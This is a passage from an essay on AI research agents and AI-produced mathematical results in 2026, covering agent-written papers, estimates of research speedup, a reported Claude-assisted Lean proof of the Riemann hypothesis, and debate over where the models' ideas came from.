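The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those the authors had pursued. But they abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. But the agents' own AI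 reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction, so a lack of good checking wasn't what held them back in this test.

In another experiment, reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers rated the papers' correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 on average, but their novelty at 3.0 and 2.2. Most reviews put the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than the main conference's.

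Agents that fail at whole projects can still double the pace of research if people do the parts they can't. If engineering takes up half of researchers' time and agents do all of it instantly, the researchers can finish twice as many projects, but no more than that until agents also take over some of the other half. This would explain why some Anthropic staff guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated a speedup of about two times for the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

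OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar division of labour, though agents' share of the work is growing quickly. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but at only 25 percent of those to write code for running models.

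New ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said they came up with the main idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named, but one member of OpenAI's staff had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage for long.

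## Mathematical and scientific results that were not in the human record

By late 2026, models were themselves supplying many of the central ideas in mathematics results. These results are a severe test of the best-author limit, because when a problem has been open for decades, everyone who wrote about it failed to solve it. Averaging out their mistakes or choosing the right specialist can't produce a proof that none of them had.

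At the start of 2026, experts expected few such results. In February, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" beyond the kinds of problems people had already solved, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes get rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many there are up to $x$. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 is equivalent to saying that the error never grows much faster than the square root of $x$:

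$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the true number of primes up to $x$, and $C$ is a constant. In October 2026, an OpenAI model became the first to prove that the error stays below $x^\theta$ for some fixed $\theta$ smaller than 1. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, thought this would have won a person "an instant Fields Medal". Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude.

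Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that they started from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a close relative of the hypothesis, in a setting that behaves like the whole numbers but is easier to work with. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts $m$ times, there are at most $d/m$ points. Calculus shows how many times a zero counts, but nobody can differentiate whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which mimics one of those repeated zeros. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, the chain needs about $\sqrt X$ links, or 1,000 for the primes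 up to a million.

Alpöge chose the direction, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. At least one earlier idea also came from an AI model. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI's model produced in October, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

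Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check one step at a time. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this is the statement people care about. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*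 (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic staff and Claude soon rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed.

The checker limit didn't apply here because people only had to judge a short statement and the definitions behind it, and could leave the other 17 million lines to software. But they don't yet understand the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

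### Proving that no shortcut exists

The determinant and the permanent are numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. In larger tables, both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 table has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ such products. A shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand multiplications, but nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists and that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

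Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November 2026. Anthropic credited its paper to Claude. The paper was 70 pages long and came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to therandomarchivist in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. The result rules out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of, so a model couldn't have proved it by trying shortcuts one at a time.

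### How many problems, and of what kind

A few famous results could be lucky exceptions, so the total number matters too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

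*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 percent, in its October release. The model solved 63 percent of those completely and proved special cases of another 27 percent. The 372 include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs, none of which had a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so it is hard to tell what kinds of mathematics the model is bad at.

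One theory was that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples. Their success would then look more like search, because a program can try one object after another until one breaks the rule. In August, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers noted that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding a counterexample. But Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, also warned that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov's proof that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes formally refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but nobody would call it a counterexample.

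Later results don't support the theory. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21 percent, were counterexamples.

A model can also search for proofs. The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks this is roughly what happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by looking much further ahead than any person could.

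Search probably mattered, but it can only succeed with a realistic amount of computation if the guesses are very good. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Suppose a proof has 50 key steps, with ten plausible options at each. Choosing at random would succeed once in $10^{50}$ attempts. A model that chose correctly 90 percent of the time would succeed about once in 200. Most of the achievement would then be knowing which steps were promising, which is much of what people mean by mathematical intuition.

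### Where the ideas came from

These results exceed the best-author limit on narrow tasks at the top of a field, where averaging and selection offer little help. They don't show that people could never have found the proofs. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He took a completely different approach from Alpöge and released an unfinished draft on the same day.

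It is harder to say whether the results exceed the pooled-knowledge limit. If pooled knowledge includes only what someone could reach by combining published results and methods, rather than every provable theorem, the Riemann proof may fall within the limit. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the proof's main tools, which include theta lifts and Galois representations, both standard before 2026. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics.

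A new connection seems closer to what happened, and the mathematician Roman Sauer saw his own work used in this way. A favourite technique of his replaces a geometric shape with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding that technique, and two papers that developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". This resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's, but the model also had to complete a long argument that depended on the connection.

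Other results seem to have added methods that people didn't have. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, people had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. If mathematicians had already known how to use the technique that way, they probably wouldn't have needed the model's example. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects the "clever new ideas" in the October papers to be useful for many other problems once people understand them.

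Nobody has sorted the borrowed ideas from the new ones across all these proofs. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results. Rubinstein and several AI systems are writing a guide to the Riemann proof, including a list of the published results it uses, but they still assume thirteen steps in the 265-page draft.

Some of the ideas may also have come from people's unpublished work. In September, OpenAI announced its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A mathematician working with an Anthropic researcher suggested the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If he were right, the result would be weaker evidence against either limit.

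### What the models had besides text

None of these results shows what a model could do from pretraining on human text alone, because the systems also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and in many cases software checked the proofs. OpenAI's models began solving open problems one after another at a pretraining loss of about 0.76, which suggests that better prediction helped, but other parts of the system had probably improved too.

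The October release at least comes close to removing human guidance. According to thezvi, the model worked mostly from a single prompt, which told it to solve each problem even if it was open. People still chose the 4,000 problems, and people had already thought most of them worth asking. Posing good questions is a large part of mathematics, and these results give little evidence about whether models can do it.

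The results also don't show that human text was necessary. The mathematical equivalent of AlphaGo Zero would be a system that started with only axioms and a proof checker. It might rediscover arithmetic and then prove endless true statements that nobody cares about. A model trained on human text can learn methods and which questions matter, so starting from that text seems to be an advantage, and it doesn't stop a system from going beyond what people have written.

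### Why performance is uneven

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a proof checker can provide a reward for good work, another attempt takes only computation, and the axioms already determine the answer. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

*Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, because no program can grade the result and nobody can repeat the event a thousand times.

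A human-written answer key can limit a model even on questions with definite answers. Suppose a model correctly completes a physics calculation that would take a leading expert a day, but the expert's own solution contains a mistake. If developers use that solution as the verifier, training will penalise the model's correct answer.

Progress is slower when nobody can state in advance what a right answer looks like. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, at least 20 times as many as a typical October proof took, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The article argues that the more a field relies on experiment rather than deduction, the safer it is from AI, since physicists need experiments to choose between logically possible theories. A model may still propose the right theory,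 but reasoning alone can't establish that it describes the universe.
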